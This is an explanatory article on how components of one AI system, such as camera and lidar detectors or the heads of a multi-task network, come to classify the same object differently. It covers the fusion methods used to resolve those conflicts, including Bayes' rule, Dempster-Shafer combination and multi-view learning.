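# When parts of one AI system classify the same thing differently

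## What counts as a contradiction inside one system?

A learned system often contains several parts that classify the same thing, and they don't always agree. For example, a driverless car may use both cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distances by timing laser pulses. The camera software might label a figure at the kerb "pedestrian" while the lidar software labels the same figure "not a pedestrian" at the same moment. The car then has two labels for the figure, exactly one of which is right. Something similar can happen in a network that makes several predictions from one photograph, or in a language model whose internal activity indicates one answer while its printed text gives another. Engineers have to tell real conflicts from apparent ones before they can address them, which is harder than the driverless car example suggests.

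### Components and their verdicts

A component is any part of a system whose output someone can read as a judgment. A verdict is the label a component gives a property, with or without a probability.

In a car, the components are usually sensor channels. Each channel has a sensor and a network that turns the sensor's data into labelled boxes around objects. Designers normally add fusion, a stage that combines the sensors' data, features or detections into one estimate. *SARFusion* (2026) describes a design for a camera-lidar detector that has a camera branch, a lidar branch and a branch that uses both. A routing module selects a branch for each candidate object.

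Other systems produce many outputs from one input. A shared network turns the input into features, which are numbers that summarise it, and small output networks, called heads, each turn those features into one kind of prediction. *Multi-Task Learning for Sparsely-Labeled Time Series* (2026) writes the output for an input x and a task i as gᵢ(f(x)), where f is the shared network and gᵢ is the head for that task. Every head receives the same f(x), so any difference between two heads' predictions for the same input arises in the heads.

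Most components compute probabilities first and derive a hard label from them. A classifier might give an object 0.4 for "pedestrian", 0.35 for "cyclist" and 0.25 for everything else, then output the most probable class, "pedestrian". A yes/no classifier usually applies a threshold, often 0.5, so if it also gives the object 0.4 for "pedestrian", it outputs "not a pedestrian". The two labels contradict each other only because the components use different rules to turn the same probability into a label. Some designs keep both the probability and the label. In *TAG* (2026), a paper on dividing images into labelled regions, the sample answer for a street photograph lists "rider" as "yes" with 0.87 beside it and "bicycle" as "yes" with 0.92.

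A component is well calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the figures to which it gives 0.8 turn out to be pedestrians. Two well-calibrated components can still disagree. If 480 of 800 figures (60%) are pedestrians, a crude component that gives 0.6 to every figure is perfectly calibrated. A sharper component is also perfectly calibrated if it gives 0.9 to 500 of the figures, 450 of them pedestrians, and 0.1 to the other 300, 30 of them pedestrians. With a threshold of 0.5, the two components give opposite labels to those 300 figures, and the sharper one labels 270 of them correctly.

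A language model's internal activations are long lists of unlabeled numbers, so researchers need an additional tool to find a classification in them. They train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the activations, such as whether a statement in the prompt is true. Researchers can then compare the probe's output with the model's answer, though they dispute whether the probe's output counts as the model's own classification.

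### The test

A contradiction within one system is a pair of verdicts, about the same property of the same thing at the same time, that cannot both be true. This definition adapts Aristotle's principle that nothing can both have and lack an attribute at the same time and in the same respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Non-contradiction* treats this claim about the world as the main version of his principle. Because the claim is about the world, it does not rule out people holding inconsistent beliefs, as most do, or components producing inconsistent labels. In engineering practice, each part of the definition takes some work to establish.

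Whether two outputs concern the same thing is partly a matter of convention. A camera channel and a lidar channel each produce boxes, and somebody has to decide which boxes belong to the same object. Evaluators face the same problem when they compare a detector's boxes with human annotations, and they use different rules. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on lidar detection, measures the overlap of two boxes as a share of the total space they cover and sets the threshold at 0.5. It notes that KITTI, an older driving benchmark, uses a threshold of 0.7 for cars. Two boxes with an overlap of 0.6 would therefore count as the same car under the first threshold but not under KITTI's. The paper also notes that nuScenes, a large collection of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore, uses the distance between the boxes' centres instead.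 *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) justifies using centres on the grounds that lidar data are often too sparse to determine an object's exact extent.

Deciding whether two outputs describe the same moment also requires a tolerance. The lidar in nuScenes spins 20 times a second, and a car moving at 15 metres per second travels 75 centimetres during each 50-millisecond turn. nuScenes has labels only for the two frames per second at which all its sensors are synchronised.

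Two statements that seem to conflict don't contradict each other if they use the same word for different properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a person who is a pitcher in the sense of a baseball player but not in the sense of a jug.

The last requirement is that the verdicts cannot both be true, so any contradiction proves that the system contains an error. If one verdict directly denies the other, as with "pedestrian" and "not a pedestrian", the contradiction also proves that one component is right. "Pedestrian" and "truck" don't prove this, because both verdicts are wrong if the object is a traffic cone.

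### Four conflicts that fail the test

Much of what engineers call disagreement between sensors consists of missed detections. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector over 187,544 annotated objects from nuScenes. Both detectors found 37.8% of the objects, the camera detector alone found 8.6%, the lidar detector alone found 22.4%, and neither found 31.2%. The study treats the 31.0% that only one detector found as disagreement between the modalities. But detectors of this kind output boxes only for the objects they find. When the lidar detector draws no box, it hasn't classified the object, so there is nothing to contradict the camera detector's label of "pedestrian". It is easy to mistake a missing classification for a negative one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,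 even Aristotle confused believing that something is false with merely not believing that it is true.

When a detector is built to box every pedestrian in view, a patch of road without a box is evidence that nobody is standing there, but that evidence weakens with distance. In the study by Cao and colleagues, the lidar detector missed 15.6% of annotated objects within 10 metres and 62.1% of those beyond 50 metres, so a missing box is fair evidence of absence close to the car and very weak evidence far away. It becomes a denial that anyone is there only if the designers make it one, for example by requiring a component to mark every patch of ground as occupied or free. The study's categories can also hide real contradictions. The paper says a detector has found an object if its box overlaps the annotated box sufficiently. This rule does not mention the label, so an object that one detector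 boxes as a pedestrian and the other as a cyclist could count as found by both.

Two channels can also differ in confidence without contradicting each other. If the camera channel gives a figure 0.95 for "pedestrian" and the lidar channel gives it 0.55, a threshold of 0.5 turns both into the same label. The gap may matter to a planner that brakes harder when confidence is high, but the labels agree. Probabilities can differ because the channels have different data. Whether a box counts as a detection also depends on the threshold. Cao and colleagues ignored boxes with a confidence below 0.3, then repeated the analysis with cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.4. A box with a score of 0.35 is a detection at the default cut-off of 0.3 and a miss at 0.4, although nothing in the detector has changed.

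Labels that change over time may all be correct. Supervisely, a company that makes annotation software, explains in its guide to the nuScenes format that an object's attributes can change while its category stays fixed. For example, a vehicle can stop or start moving, and a bicycle can gain or lose its rider. If the category changes, at least one label must be wrong, because a vehicle does not turn into a bicycle. An Uber test car's system changed its category for a woman pushing a bicycle in the seconds before the car killed her in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Even so, a component that replaces its old label with a new one does not contradict itself, because it holds only one label at any given moment. A contradiction arises if another part of the system, such as a tracker that stores labels from earlier frames, still applies the old label to the present.

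The hardest false alarms to spot come from mismatched label schemes. *CorrMem* (2026) reproduces the annotation rules of Cityscapes, a set of street photographs. To label a human with a bicycle, annotators imagine the human moving one metre and choose "person" if the human would walk. *SemanticKITTI* (2019), which labels individual lidar points, uses "bicyclist" for anyone riding a bicycle or standing within arm's reach of one, and for the bicycle itself. If someone is pushing a bicycle, a camera network trained on the photographs would therefore return "person" and a lidar network trained on the point labels would return "bicyclist", each correctly by its own rules. The rules differ partly because of the sensor. *SemanticKITTI* has no separate class for riders because a single lidar scan is too sparse to separate a rider from the vehicle.

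Two components can correctly give overlapping boxes different labels when the boxes mark different objects. Waymo's rules, also reproduced in *CorrMem*, label a person pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian and leave the bicycle out of that label. If one component boxes the person as "pedestrian" and another boxes the bicycle as "bicycle", the boxes overlap but both labels are right.

Engineers can translate one scheme into another, but the translation can lose distinctions. *BikeScenes* (2025), a lidar dataset for cycling, reduces its 29 classes to 19 and merges "bike path" into "road" so that its results can be compared with those of models trained on *SemanticKITTI*. This removes the spurious conflict between the two labels, but the merged labels can no longer record a real disagreement about whether a surface is a bike path.

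### Broken constraints, rival models and related questions

Some conflicts involve different properties. In *Robust Learning Through Cross-Task Consistency*, Zamir, Sax and colleagues give the example of an object detector that finds a ball in part of an image while a depth estimator returns a flat surface for the same region. These outputs conflict only because balls are round. A rule like this, which valid combinations of verdicts must satisfy, is called a constraint. Another example is "every dog is an animal." In *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019) write constraints as implications of the form "if these predictions hold, those must hold too." They call a prediction incorrect if it disagrees with what is known to be true, and a set of predictions inconsistent if it breaks a known rule. Checking for inconsistency therefore requires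 the predictions and the rule, but not the correct answers.

A direct contradiction logically guarantees an error, but a broken constraint guarantees one only if the constraint is true and applies to the case, so anyone who uses constraints to find errors has to defend them too. Zamir and colleagues conclude that either the "ball" label or the flat surface estimate has to be wrong. But suppose the image shows a poster of a ball. The depth estimator is right that the surface is flat, and whether the detector is wrong depends on whether its label "ball" was meant to cover pictures of balls.

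Separately trained models can also disagree. Researchers use the term predictive multiplicity when several models fit the same data about equally well but give different predictions for the same case. If a bank trains two such models and uses only one, the disagreement bears on its choice of model but is not a contradiction inside one system. If the bank uses both and averages their outputs, the models become components of one system, and their predictions can contradict each other within it. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) deliberately creates this multiplicity inside a single network. It trains several heads to fit the same labelled examples while making their predictions on another set of inputs as close to statistically independent as possible. In its example of telling cows from camels, the heads come to disagree about ambiguous images, such as a cow in the desert.

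A single component can also give inconsistent answers to related inputs. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) imagine a forecasting model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. The model should then give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because a team must survive it to win the tournament. If the model gives a lower chance, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, but the two forecasts alone don't show which. The researchers also tested the chess program Leela Chess Zero and found positions where turning the board, which should make no difference, changed the estimated chance of winning by up to 69%.

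Li and colleagues found the same fault in a model that judges whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. If sentence P entails H, and H contradicts Z, then P must contradict Z. When the model gave the first two verdicts for a triple of sentences, it failed to give the third about 46% of the time. These failures have the same logic as broken constraints, but identifying them requires a rule that connects several inputs. Components can contradict each other on a single input, or at a single moment on the road.

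Three settings meet that description, and they differ in how the conflicting classifications are used, if at all. In a car, later software uses them within a fraction of a second. In a model with several heads, some may go unused. *What's in your Head?* (2021) describes language models in which one target head supplies the output for a given input and the other heads' predictions are typically ignored. When one of the classifications comes from a probe, the conflict may be visible only to the researchers who trained the probe.

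| Setting | Components whose verdicts may clash | Who or what reads the verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | A camera channel and a lidar channel | A fusion stage or a router, as in *SARFusion*; engineers during testing |
| Heads | Two heads on one shared network | The person or software that needs each task's result; in the systems of *What's in your Head?*, usually only the target head has a reader |
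| Internal state against answer | A probe reading and the model's final answer | Researchers read the probe; the user reads the answer |

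## Why do sensors label the same object differently, and how is one label chosen?

Cameras, lidar and radar measure different physical quantities, so the same object may be easy to classify from one sensor's data and hard to classify from another's. The car needs one description of the road to act on, so engineers can merge the sensors' data before labeling anything, or label each sensor's data separately and then combine the labels by a rule. Two reasonable rules can produce opposite final labels from the same pair of sensor labels, because they make different assumptions about how often the sensors err and whether they err together.

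### What each sensor measures

A camera records the brightness and colour of light from each direction. Its images contain the texture and detail that distinguish a cyclist from a pedestrian, but an ordinary single-lens camera doesn't measure distance, so software has to estimate it from cues such as apparent size. Lidar measures distance directly and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points, without colour. Radar measures distance from the echoes of radio waves, and speed from the change in their frequency when an object moves towards or away from the sensor. Its spatial resolution is low, so it captures little of an object's shape. *All You Need for Object Detection* (Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of perception in driverless cars, rates the ability to classify objects as very high for cameras, moderate for lidar and low for radar. It adds that metal road signs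 and guardrails can reflect radar signals in ways that cause false detections, so a radar channel may report an obstacle where the camera image shows an empty lane.

A lidar gets fewer points from an object that is smaller or farther away. Its laser pulses leave the sensor at fixed angles, so the gaps between them widen with distance, and the number of points that land on an object falls roughly with the square of the distance. An object that returns 200 points at 10 metres returns about 8 at 50 metres. That may be enough to recognise the outline of something large, but a traffic cone at 50 metres may return one point or none. The number of camera pixels on an object falls in the same proportion, but a camera has far more pixels than a lidar has pulses, so a small object can remain recognisable in the image after its lidar points have become too few to classify.

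Darkness mostly affects cameras. The survey rates cameras as poor at night, and lidar and radar as very good. In rain, fog, snow and dust, it rates cameras and lidar as poor and radar as very good. Another passage in the survey calls lidar accurate and reliable in heavy rain, snow and fog. The poor rating is more plausible, since water droplets and snowflakes scatter laser light and the survey's discussion of open problems lists bad weather among lidar's weaknesses.

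Sensors that each work well can still disagree because of errors in timing or alignment. According to the survey, cameras take 30 to 60 images a second and lidar completes 10 to 20 scans. Unless software corrects for how far objects move between the two measurements, the camera and lidar channels may place the same car at different points on the road. Engineers also have to calibrate the sensors by measuring exactly where each one sits and which way it points. If the recorded direction of the lidar is wrong by one degree, a point 50 metres away shifts by about 87 centimetres, more than the width of a person. Points from a pedestrian may then line up with a neighbouring cyclist in the image, and the software would treat labels for two different people as conflicting labels for the same person.

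### How often a camera and a lidar detector differ

The October 2026 preprint by Cao and colleagues shows how strongly the results of a camera-only detector (StreamPETR) and a lidar-only detector (TransFusion-L) differ depending on an object's size and distance. The table breaks down the study's overall percentages by kind of object and by distance.

| Objects | Both found | Camera alone | Lidar alone | Neither |
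|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.8 | 8.6 | 22.4 | 31.2 |
| Trucks | 46.5 | 2.9 | 24.2 | 26.4 |
| Cars | 52.1 | 5.3 | 19.6 | 23.0 |
| Pedestrians | 28.4 | 13.7 | 20.8 | 37.1 |
| Bicycles | 21.3 | 14.2 | 18.5 | 46.0 |
| Traffic cones | 30.2 | 16.8 | 14.3 | 38.7 |
| 0–10 metres | 70.9 | 10.4 | 13.5 | 5.2 |
| 10–30 metres | 46.2 | 11.3 | 22.8 | 19.7 |
| 30–50 metres | 30.2 | 7.7 | 26.9 | 35.2 |
| Over 50 metres | 19.1 | 3.8 | 18.8 | 58.3 |

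The camera detector was most useful on its own for small objects. It alone found 16.8% of traffic cones but only 2.9% of trucks. Cones are the only class in the table for which the camera detector alone found more objects than the lidar detector alone.

The share of objects that only the camera detector found peaks at 11.3% between 10 and 30 metres. The researchers attribute this to lidar points having already thinned out at that distance while images are still sharp. They argue that this contradicts the usual assumption that lidar is the better sensor at short range. The numbers support a weaker claim, because the peak is less than one percentage point above the camera's share within 10 metres, and between 10 and 30 metres twice as many objects were found only by the lidar detector as only by the camera detector. The argument for the camera at short range depends on small objects.

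The detectors also confirm each other less often as distance increases. Among objects that at least one detector found, the share found by only one rises from 25% within 10 metres to 54% beyond 50 metres. If a car's software required both detectors to find an object before braking, it would discard more than half of the detected objects beyond 50 metres.

The gap between the detectors also depends on direction. The lidar detector found 7 percentage points more of the objects in front of the car than the camera detector did, and 20 points more of those behind it. The researchers suggest that the rear camera's wider lens causes the larger gap behind the car.

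Some of the disagreement comes from software, though. When the researchers replaced StreamPETR with two weaker camera detectors, keeping the photographs and the lidar detector the same, the share of pedestrians that only the camera detector found fell from 13.7% to 9.5% with one and 6.4% with the other. That share was higher for pedestrians than for cars with all three camera detectors, and also on recordings from KITTI and Waymo. The difference between pedestrians and cars therefore seems to reflect the sensors, but the exact percentages depend heavily on the software.

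Because the study measures detection rather than classification, it can't show how often the two channels give the same object contradictory labels. It counts only missed objects, not false or badly placed boxes. It also doesn't measure weather or lighting, because the recordings don't describe them for each object.

Cao and colleagues also tested whether their counts could improve detectors that already combine the two sensors. They built a map that predicts what share of objects each single-sensor detector would find in each patch of ground around the car. The prediction uses distance, direction and the density of lidar points, and they fitted it to recordings they kept out of the final test. They then added the map to four detectors and retrained less than 4% of each detector's parameters.

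The researchers scored the results by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a detector finds more objects and draws fewer false boxes. TransFusion gained 1.3 points, BEVFusion 1.1, FUTR3D 0.4, and GAFusion 0.1, which was not statistically significant. Retraining BEVFusion without the map raised its score by 0.3, so the map accounts for about 0.8 of its 1.1 points. A map of random values lowered the score by 0.2. The researchers report these controls only for BEVFusion. If retraining alone helps FUTR3D as much as it helped BEVFusion, the map adds only about 0.1 points to FUTR3D's score.

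### Merging data, features or verdicts

Engineers can fuse sensor data at three stages, and the stage determines whether a disagreement between sensors can still be seen. At the earliest stage, software merges the raw data. For example, it can give each lidar point the colour of the matching camera pixel and pass the coloured points to a single network. Neither sensor produces its own label, so there are no separate labels to compare. A conflict shows up only as odd data, such as points in the shape of a lamp post with the colours of the person beside it.

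BEVFusion instead combines features before a detector assigns labels. It turns the camera images and lidar points into two sets of features, each arranged as a map of the ground seen from above. The camera features may fit "pedestrian" better and the lidar features "traffic cone", but this conflict is spread over many unlabelled numbers. To expose it, engineers can attach a separate labelling head to each set of features. They can also run single-sensor detectors beside the fused one, as Cao and colleagues did, although a separate detector may rely on different evidence than the fused network does.

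The last option is to merge the channels' final decisions. Each channel detects objects separately, and a later stage matches the boxes and chooses a label. Software can record both labels before it chooses, so contradictions are easy to find. Haeri Boroujeni and colleagues list inconsistent decisions as a drawback of this approach, but it only exposes conflicts in the sensors' data that would exist under any design.

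The main drawback of merging scores is that each channel discards detail when it reduces its data to a box and a score. In tests by Cao and colleagues, a system that merged the two detectors' scores reached 66.7 mAP. That was 1.2 points above the lidar detector, the better of the two alone (65.5), and 1.8 points below BEVFusion, which fuses features, before the map was added (68.5). The comparison involves only one system of each kind, so the gap could differ for others.

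### Priority rules and learned weights

Tesla and Waymo disagree about whether a car needs more than one kind of sensor, but a car that has several needs a way to resolve conflicts between them. The simplest is a fixed priority, such as taking an object's class from the camera, its position from lidar and its speed from radar. Such a rule is easy to understand and predict. But it uses the camera's class day or night, even when the camera channel's confidence is low and the lidar channel's is high.

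Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Information Coordination as a Bridge*, soften these priorities into weights. Their system has a camera channel, a lidar channel, a radar channel and a channel that runs BEVFusion. It first converts the lidar, radar and BEVFusion detections to a common set of coordinates and matches those that seem to be the same object. It then projects each matched object into the camera image to find the corresponding camera box. A channel's weight for a given attribute is the product of five factors:

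- how suitable the sensor is for that attribute, so that lidar counts more for position and radar for speed;
- how reliable the channel has been in recent frames;
- how confident the channel is in the current detection;
- how uncertain its measurement is;
- how closely it agrees with the system's current estimate.

For class labels, the system averages the channels' probabilities with these weights and picks the class with the highest result. Suppose the camera channel gives the figure at the kerb a 0.9 probability of being a pedestrian and the lidar channel gives it 0.2. If the camera's weight is 0.6, the average is 0.62 and the label is "pedestrian", but if the weight is 0.4, the average is 0.48 and the label is "not a pedestrian". When the winning probability is low, or a measurement is too far from the fused estimate, the system marks the attribute as ambiguous. It also records which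 sensors contributed, so an engineer can trace the result.

Some contradictions never reach this vote, because the matching stage penalises pairs of detections with different classes and links camera boxes only to objects of a compatible class. If the camera channel labels an object "pedestrian" and the lidar channel labels it "traffic cone", the system may treat the two boxes as unrelated. It keeps an unmatched camera box as a note about the image but doesn't normally add it as an object on the road. The final description could then contain a traffic cone, no pedestrian and no sign of a conflict. The agreement factor carries a related risk, because it reduces the weight of any channel that disagrees with the current estimate, even if that channel is right.

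In a network that fuses features, training sets the weights. Cao and colleagues object that nobody can look up, before the car is on the road, how much weight each sensor will get in a given place. Their map is meant to make part of this weighting explicit. Each sensor's learned weight is multiplied by the share of objects that sensor is predicted to find, raised to a power set in training. Suppose the map predicts 40% for the camera and 80% for lidar, and their learned weights are equal. With a power of 1, the camera gets a third of the total weight and lidar two thirds. With a power of 2, the camera gets a fifth and lidar four fifths. Engineers can inspect the map, but this is only a partial check because the final weights also depend on the features.

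### Combining probabilities

A weighted average always lies between the probabilities that go into it. Bayes' rule can give a result above or below both, because it uses each sensor's data to adjust an initial estimate, called the prior. Here the prior is the probability that a figure at the kerb is a pedestrian before either sensor's data are taken into account.

The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. It requires both channels to be well calibrated and to start from the same prior. Their errors must also be independent, so that once we know whether the figure is a pedestrian, the camera's output tells us nothing more about the lidar's. The fused odds are then:

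fused odds = (camera odds × lidar odds) ÷ prior odds

The camera's probability of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9, and the lidar's 0.2 to odds of 1/4. If one figure in ten is a pedestrian, the prior probability is 0.1 and the prior odds are 1/9. The fused odds are 9 × 1/4 ÷ 1/9 = 20.25, which is a probability of about 0.95. That is higher than the camera's 0.9, even though the lidar channel's hard label is "not a pedestrian". The lidar data are evidence for a pedestrian because they raised the probability from 0.1 to 0.2, but that is still below the threshold of 0.5.

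With a prior of 0.5, the prior odds are 1 and the fused odds are 2.25, which is a probability of about 0.69. The lidar's 0.2 is now below the prior, so it counts as evidence against "pedestrian". With a prior of 0.8, the fused probability drops to 0.36 and the label changes. The two channels output the same probabilities in all three cases, so a system can't distinguish the cases if it keeps only the channels' hard labels, or if it keeps the probabilities without the prior.

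Engineers can get the prior wrong without noticing. A classifier learns from its training examples how common each class is, so if half the figures in a network's training set are pedestrians, its output has a prior of about 0.5 for pedestrians built in. If only a tenth of the figures on real streets are pedestrians, engineers have to correct the output before they use it. If the camera and lidar networks learned from different mixtures of examples, each needs its own correction.

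The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful. Fog can degrade camera images and lidar scans together, and a parked van can hide the same half of a pedestrian from both. In the extreme case, the second channel copies the first. If both report 0.9 and the prior is 0.1, the formula gives 0.999, but the right answer is still 0.9 because the copy adds no information. The system by Liu and colleagues can make a milder form of this error, because its BEVFusion channel uses camera and lidar data that also enter the vote through their own channels. The system fuses positions from overlapping sources with a formula designed to avoid overconfidence, but its vote on class labels has no such correction.

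### Dempster-Shafer combination and Zadeh's example

A probability of 0.5 may mean that a sensor has strong evidence both for and against a label, or that it has no evidence. Dempster-Shafer theory separates these cases. Each sensor distributes a total mass of 1 over sets of labels. Mass on a single label supports that label. Mass on a set of several labels supports the set without favouring any member, so mass on the set of all labels represents ignorance.

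Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying every mass from the first by every mass from the second. Each product goes to the labels that the two sets have in common. If they have none in common, the product counts as conflict, and the sum of these products is the conflict mass, K. The rule then discards the conflict and divides everything else by 1 − K so that the total is 1 again:

m(A) = [sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all B and C whose overlap is A] ÷ (1 − K)

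For the figure at the kerb, suppose the camera channel puts 0.8 on "pedestrian" and leaves 0.2 undecided, while the lidar channel puts 0.6 on "not a pedestrian" and leaves 0.4 undecided. If we split the undecided mass evenly, the probabilities of "pedestrian" are again 0.9 and 0.2. The conflict mass is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The remaining products are 0.32 for "pedestrian", 0.12 for "not a pedestrian" and 0.08 undecided, and dividing them by 1 − 0.48 = 0.52 gives 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15. Splitting the 0.15 evenly gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.69, which is also the result of Bayes' rule with a prior of 0.5.

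K is an imperfect measure of disagreement. If two sources both assign 0.5 to "pedestrian" and 0.5 to "not a pedestrian", K is 0.5 even though their assignments are identical.

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from Lotfi Zadeh. His *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986) recast the theory in terms of database queries to clarify what was controversial about it. *Peeling algorithm on Zadeh’s Example* sets out his example of two doctors who examine the same patient. The first gives meningitis a probability of 0.99, the second gives concussion 0.99, and both give a brain tumour 0.01. Only the tumour gets mass from both doctors, with a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Everything else is conflict, so K is 0.9999. Dempster's rule divides 0.0001 by 1 − K, which gives 1, so it makes the tumour certain although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

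One reply is that the rule is right and the inputs are unreasonable. The first doctor rules out concussion by giving it a probability of zero, and the second does the same for meningitis. If both are right to do so, only the tumour is left. Bayes' rule with equal priors gives the same answer. But the problem doesn't depend on exact zeros. If each doctor gave the other's diagnosis a probability of one in a million, the tumour would still come out at about 98%. Overconfident classifiers can produce probabilities that small, so the example is relevant to sensors too. Dividing by 1 − K also hides how little the sources agreed. Unless the system reports K with the result, it looks the same as if both doctors had been certain of a tumour.

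A second reply is to discount sources that may be unreliable before combining them. Discounting reduces all of a source's masses by the same proportion and moves the amount removed to the set of all labels. Discounting each doctor by only 1% is enough to remove the strange result, since Dempster's rule then gives meningitis and concussion 0.49 each and the tumour 0.015. Choosing the discount is difficult because it requires evidence about each source's past errors. *Evidential Deep Partial Multi-View Classification With Discount Fusion* (2024) describes a method that learns the discounts as parameters during training.

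Other researchers changed the rule. Philippe Smets kept the conflict mass instead of rescaling the other masses to remove it, and treated it as a sign that the correct label might not be on the list. Ronald Yager moved it to the set of all labels to represent ignorance about which one is correct. The disjunctive rule assumes only that at least one source is reliable, so it assigns each product of the sources' masses to the combined set of labels from both sources. *Peeling algorithm on Zadeh's Example* reanalyses the case and reaches the same result as this rule. The table applies each method to the two doctors' diagnoses.

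| Method | Result for Zadeh's patient |
|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | Tumour 1 |
| Dempster's rule after a 1% discount | Meningitis 0.490, concussion 0.490, tumour 0.015, undecided 0.005 |
| Smets | Tumour 0.0001, conflict 0.9999 |
| Yager | Tumour 0.0001, undecided 0.9999 |
| Disjunctive rule | Meningitis or concussion 0.9801, meningitis or tumour 0.0099, concussion or tumour 0.0099, tumour 0.0001 |

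The disjunctive result, that the patient has meningitis or concussion, is probably closest to what most people would conclude from the two reports. No method in the table chooses between the two diagnoses, because the doctors' reports are symmetrical and finding out which source is at fault takes further evidence. A car that uses the disjunctive rule would often be left with "pedestrian or traffic cone" and would need another rule to decide whether to brake.

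### Networks trained on conflicting views

Researchers in multi-view learning train networks to combine views in this way. A view is any set of data or features that describes an item, so a camera image and a lidar scan are two views of a street. In one common design, a network for each view estimates the amount of evidence for every class. *Structure-Aware Prototype Guided Trusted Multi-View Classification* (2025) presents this as a remedy for the overconfidence of standard classifiers. The mass for each class is its evidence divided by the sum of the total evidence and the number of classes. The uncertainty is the number of classes divided by the same sum. With two classes, 8 units of evidence for "pedestrian" and none for "not a pedestrian" give a mass of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2, the camera's numbers in the example above. Three units for "not a pedestrian" and none for "pedestrian"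 give the lidar's 0.6 and 0.4.

Some of these systems, including the one in *Trusted Multi-view Learning under Noisy Supervision* (2024), then apply Dempster's rule. In the example, the fused uncertainty is 0.15, lower than that of either channel, although the channels contradict each other. *Reliable Conflictive Multi-View Learning* (Xu, Si and colleagues, 2024) argues that a conflicting channel should instead make the system less certain. Its method, ECML, averages the evidence. The average is 4 units for "pedestrian" and 1.5 against, which gives masses of 0.53 and 0.20 and an uncertainty of 0.27.

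Averaging avoids the automatic fall in uncertainty, but the fused uncertainty still depends only on the total amount of evidence, not on whether the views conflict. If the lidar's 3 units had supported "pedestrian", ECML's uncertainty would still have been 0.27. Dempster's rule would have given 0.08 instead of 0.15, so the rule that Xu and colleagues criticise does distinguish agreement from conflict in this case. ECML measures conflict separately, by multiplying the distance between two views' probabilities by how certain each view is. For the figure at the kerb, this is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 0.34. ECML uses this measure to reduce conflict during training, but not when it fuses the views of a new item.

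The researchers tested ECML on six datasets, creating conflicts in the test items by adding noise or replacing one view with a view from a different class. On PIE, which has 680 items in 68 classes, ECML classified 84.0% of the items in the altered test set correctly, compared with 68.2% for the best competing method. On Scene15, a set of indoor and outdoor scenes, the figures were 57.0% and 48.4%. On the other four datasets, ECML led by 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points. Conflict still reduced ECML's accuracy considerably, from 98.5% on normal items to 76.5% on the altered set for a dataset of bird photographs with text descriptions. None of the datasets contains data from driving sensors, and noise or a swapped view is a crude substitute for fog or a badly aligned lidar.

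The paper motivates its averaging with the example of two people watching coloured balls being drawn from a box. One has normal colour vision and the other can't tell red from green, so one may report a red ball as red and the other as green. If nobody knows that either is colour-blind, averaging their reports is reasonable. But the reports conflict only because the colour-blind observer has to name a single colour. If that observer could report "red or green", Dempster's rule would combine the two reports into "red" with no conflict. *Multi-view Random-set Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a view's data may support a group of classes without distinguishing between them, and that requiring a single class then asks for more information than the data contain. For example, a lidar channel with five points on an object could report "pedestrian or traffic cone", and the camera's report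 could be used to choose between them.

Later tests also cast doubt on the reliability figures that ECML produces. *Correlation-Aware Evidential Fusion for Trusted Multi-View Classification* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the original paper, reports ECML's calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, on six collections. The error ranged from 54% to 88%. On a set of leaves from 100 plant species, ECML was right 91.8% of the time but had a calibration error of 88.4%, so its average confidence must have been very low. A car that slowed whenever such a system gave low confidence would slow almost all the time, even though the labels were usually correct.

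The new method, CAFE, is designed to handle views that share information. In the paper's example, two forward-facing views indicate a safe road, while a third, from another angle, shows a cyclist. If the system counts the two similar views as independent, they can outweigh the third. CAFE compares the evidence from each pair of views and discounts a view's contribution more when the two are similar. It also uses a network to examine all the views together, and it learns how much weight to give each source for each item.

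CAFE had the highest accuracy on all six collections, averaging 90.2% compared with 87.8% for the next best method. Its average calibration error was 7.0%, compared with 18.9% for the best competitor. When the researchers added up to four copies of existing views, which supplied no new information, CAFE's average accuracy fell by 3.4%, while the reported drops for four other methods ranged from 7.5% to 35.7%.

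These results show that CAFE handles copied views well, but its discount can also weaken correct evidence from independent sensors. The discount grows with the similarity of two views' evidence for the current item, whether that similarity comes from shared data or from independent sensors that are both right. If a camera and a lidar independently provide strong evidence of a pedestrian while a faulty radar channel indicates an empty road, CAFE discounts the camera and lidar most. CAFE's learned weights may compensate for this, but the tests with copied views can't show whether they do. To tell shared errors from independent confirmation, engineers need to know how often the sensors have been wrong together in the past, which they can't learn from the labels for a single object.

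## Why do the heads of one network contradict each other?

Two heads on one network work from the same data, unlike a camera and a lidar, so contradictions between them usually come from training. Each head learns to match its own labels, and ordinary training doesn't penalize outputs that can't be true together.

### Separate losses

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels. When a network has several heads, engineers usually calculate a loss for each head and minimise the sum.

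Suppose a network has a "dog" head and an "animal" head, and it turns a photograph of a dog among soft toys into two features. One feature measures how dog-like the shape is and has a value of 1. The other measures how much the scene resembles a toy shop and has a value of 0.5. Each head multiplies the features by its own weights and adds the results to get a score, s. The logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s)), then turns the score into a probability:

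- dog: s = (0.8 × 1) − (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.4, so the probability is 0.6;
- animal: s = (0.2 × 1) − (1.2 × 0.5) = −0.4, so the probability is 0.4.

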